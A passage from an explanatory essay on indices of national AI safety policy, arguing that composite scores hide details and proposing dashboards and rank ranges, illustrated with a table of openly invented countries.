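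Influence is more likely to affect an index's choice of indicators than its scores, and it doesn't have to come from a funder. CAIDP campaigned for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and one of its 12 metrics is whether a country has endorsed that treaty. CAIDP is open about this, and a group that believes in the treaty would naturally include it. But a government that opposed the treaty for good reasons would still lose the point.

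### Keeping the indicators separate

A dashboard shows each indicator in its own unit and doesn't combine them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026) does roughly this, with separate sections on strategies, legislation and public investment. A dashboard for A, B and C might look like this, with a few more invented facts:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
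| Models tested, out of those that qualified | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 16 |
| Public spending on safety research | £20m | £50m | £80m |
| Of which new since 2025 | £20m | £5m | Not published |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | None | 72 hours |
| Source of the figures | Institute's reports | Minister's statement | Audited accounts |

The index hid that B tested every model that qualified, though it had fewer to test than A, and that most of B's spending is old. Without an index, C's "not published" stays visible as a gap, whereas an index would have to fill it in or drop the indicator.

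Dashboards are harder to use than a single figure like NATO's 2%, and no newspaper will print fifteen rows for each of 40 countries. Governments can also choose to quote only their best rows, as Spain did on defence. *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026), from the technology industry alliance WITSA, describes a compromise. WITSA gives each economy seven separate scores and a combined one but deliberately publishes no overall ranking, though a journalist could still make one by sorting the combined scores.

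A better compromise would be to publish the dashboard along with the range of ranks each country gets under many sets of weights. A and C could each come anywhere from first to third, so a tracker shouldn't rank one above the other. But a fourth country that tested one model and spent £5 million would come last under any weights, so its government couldn't blame its rank on the choice of weights.
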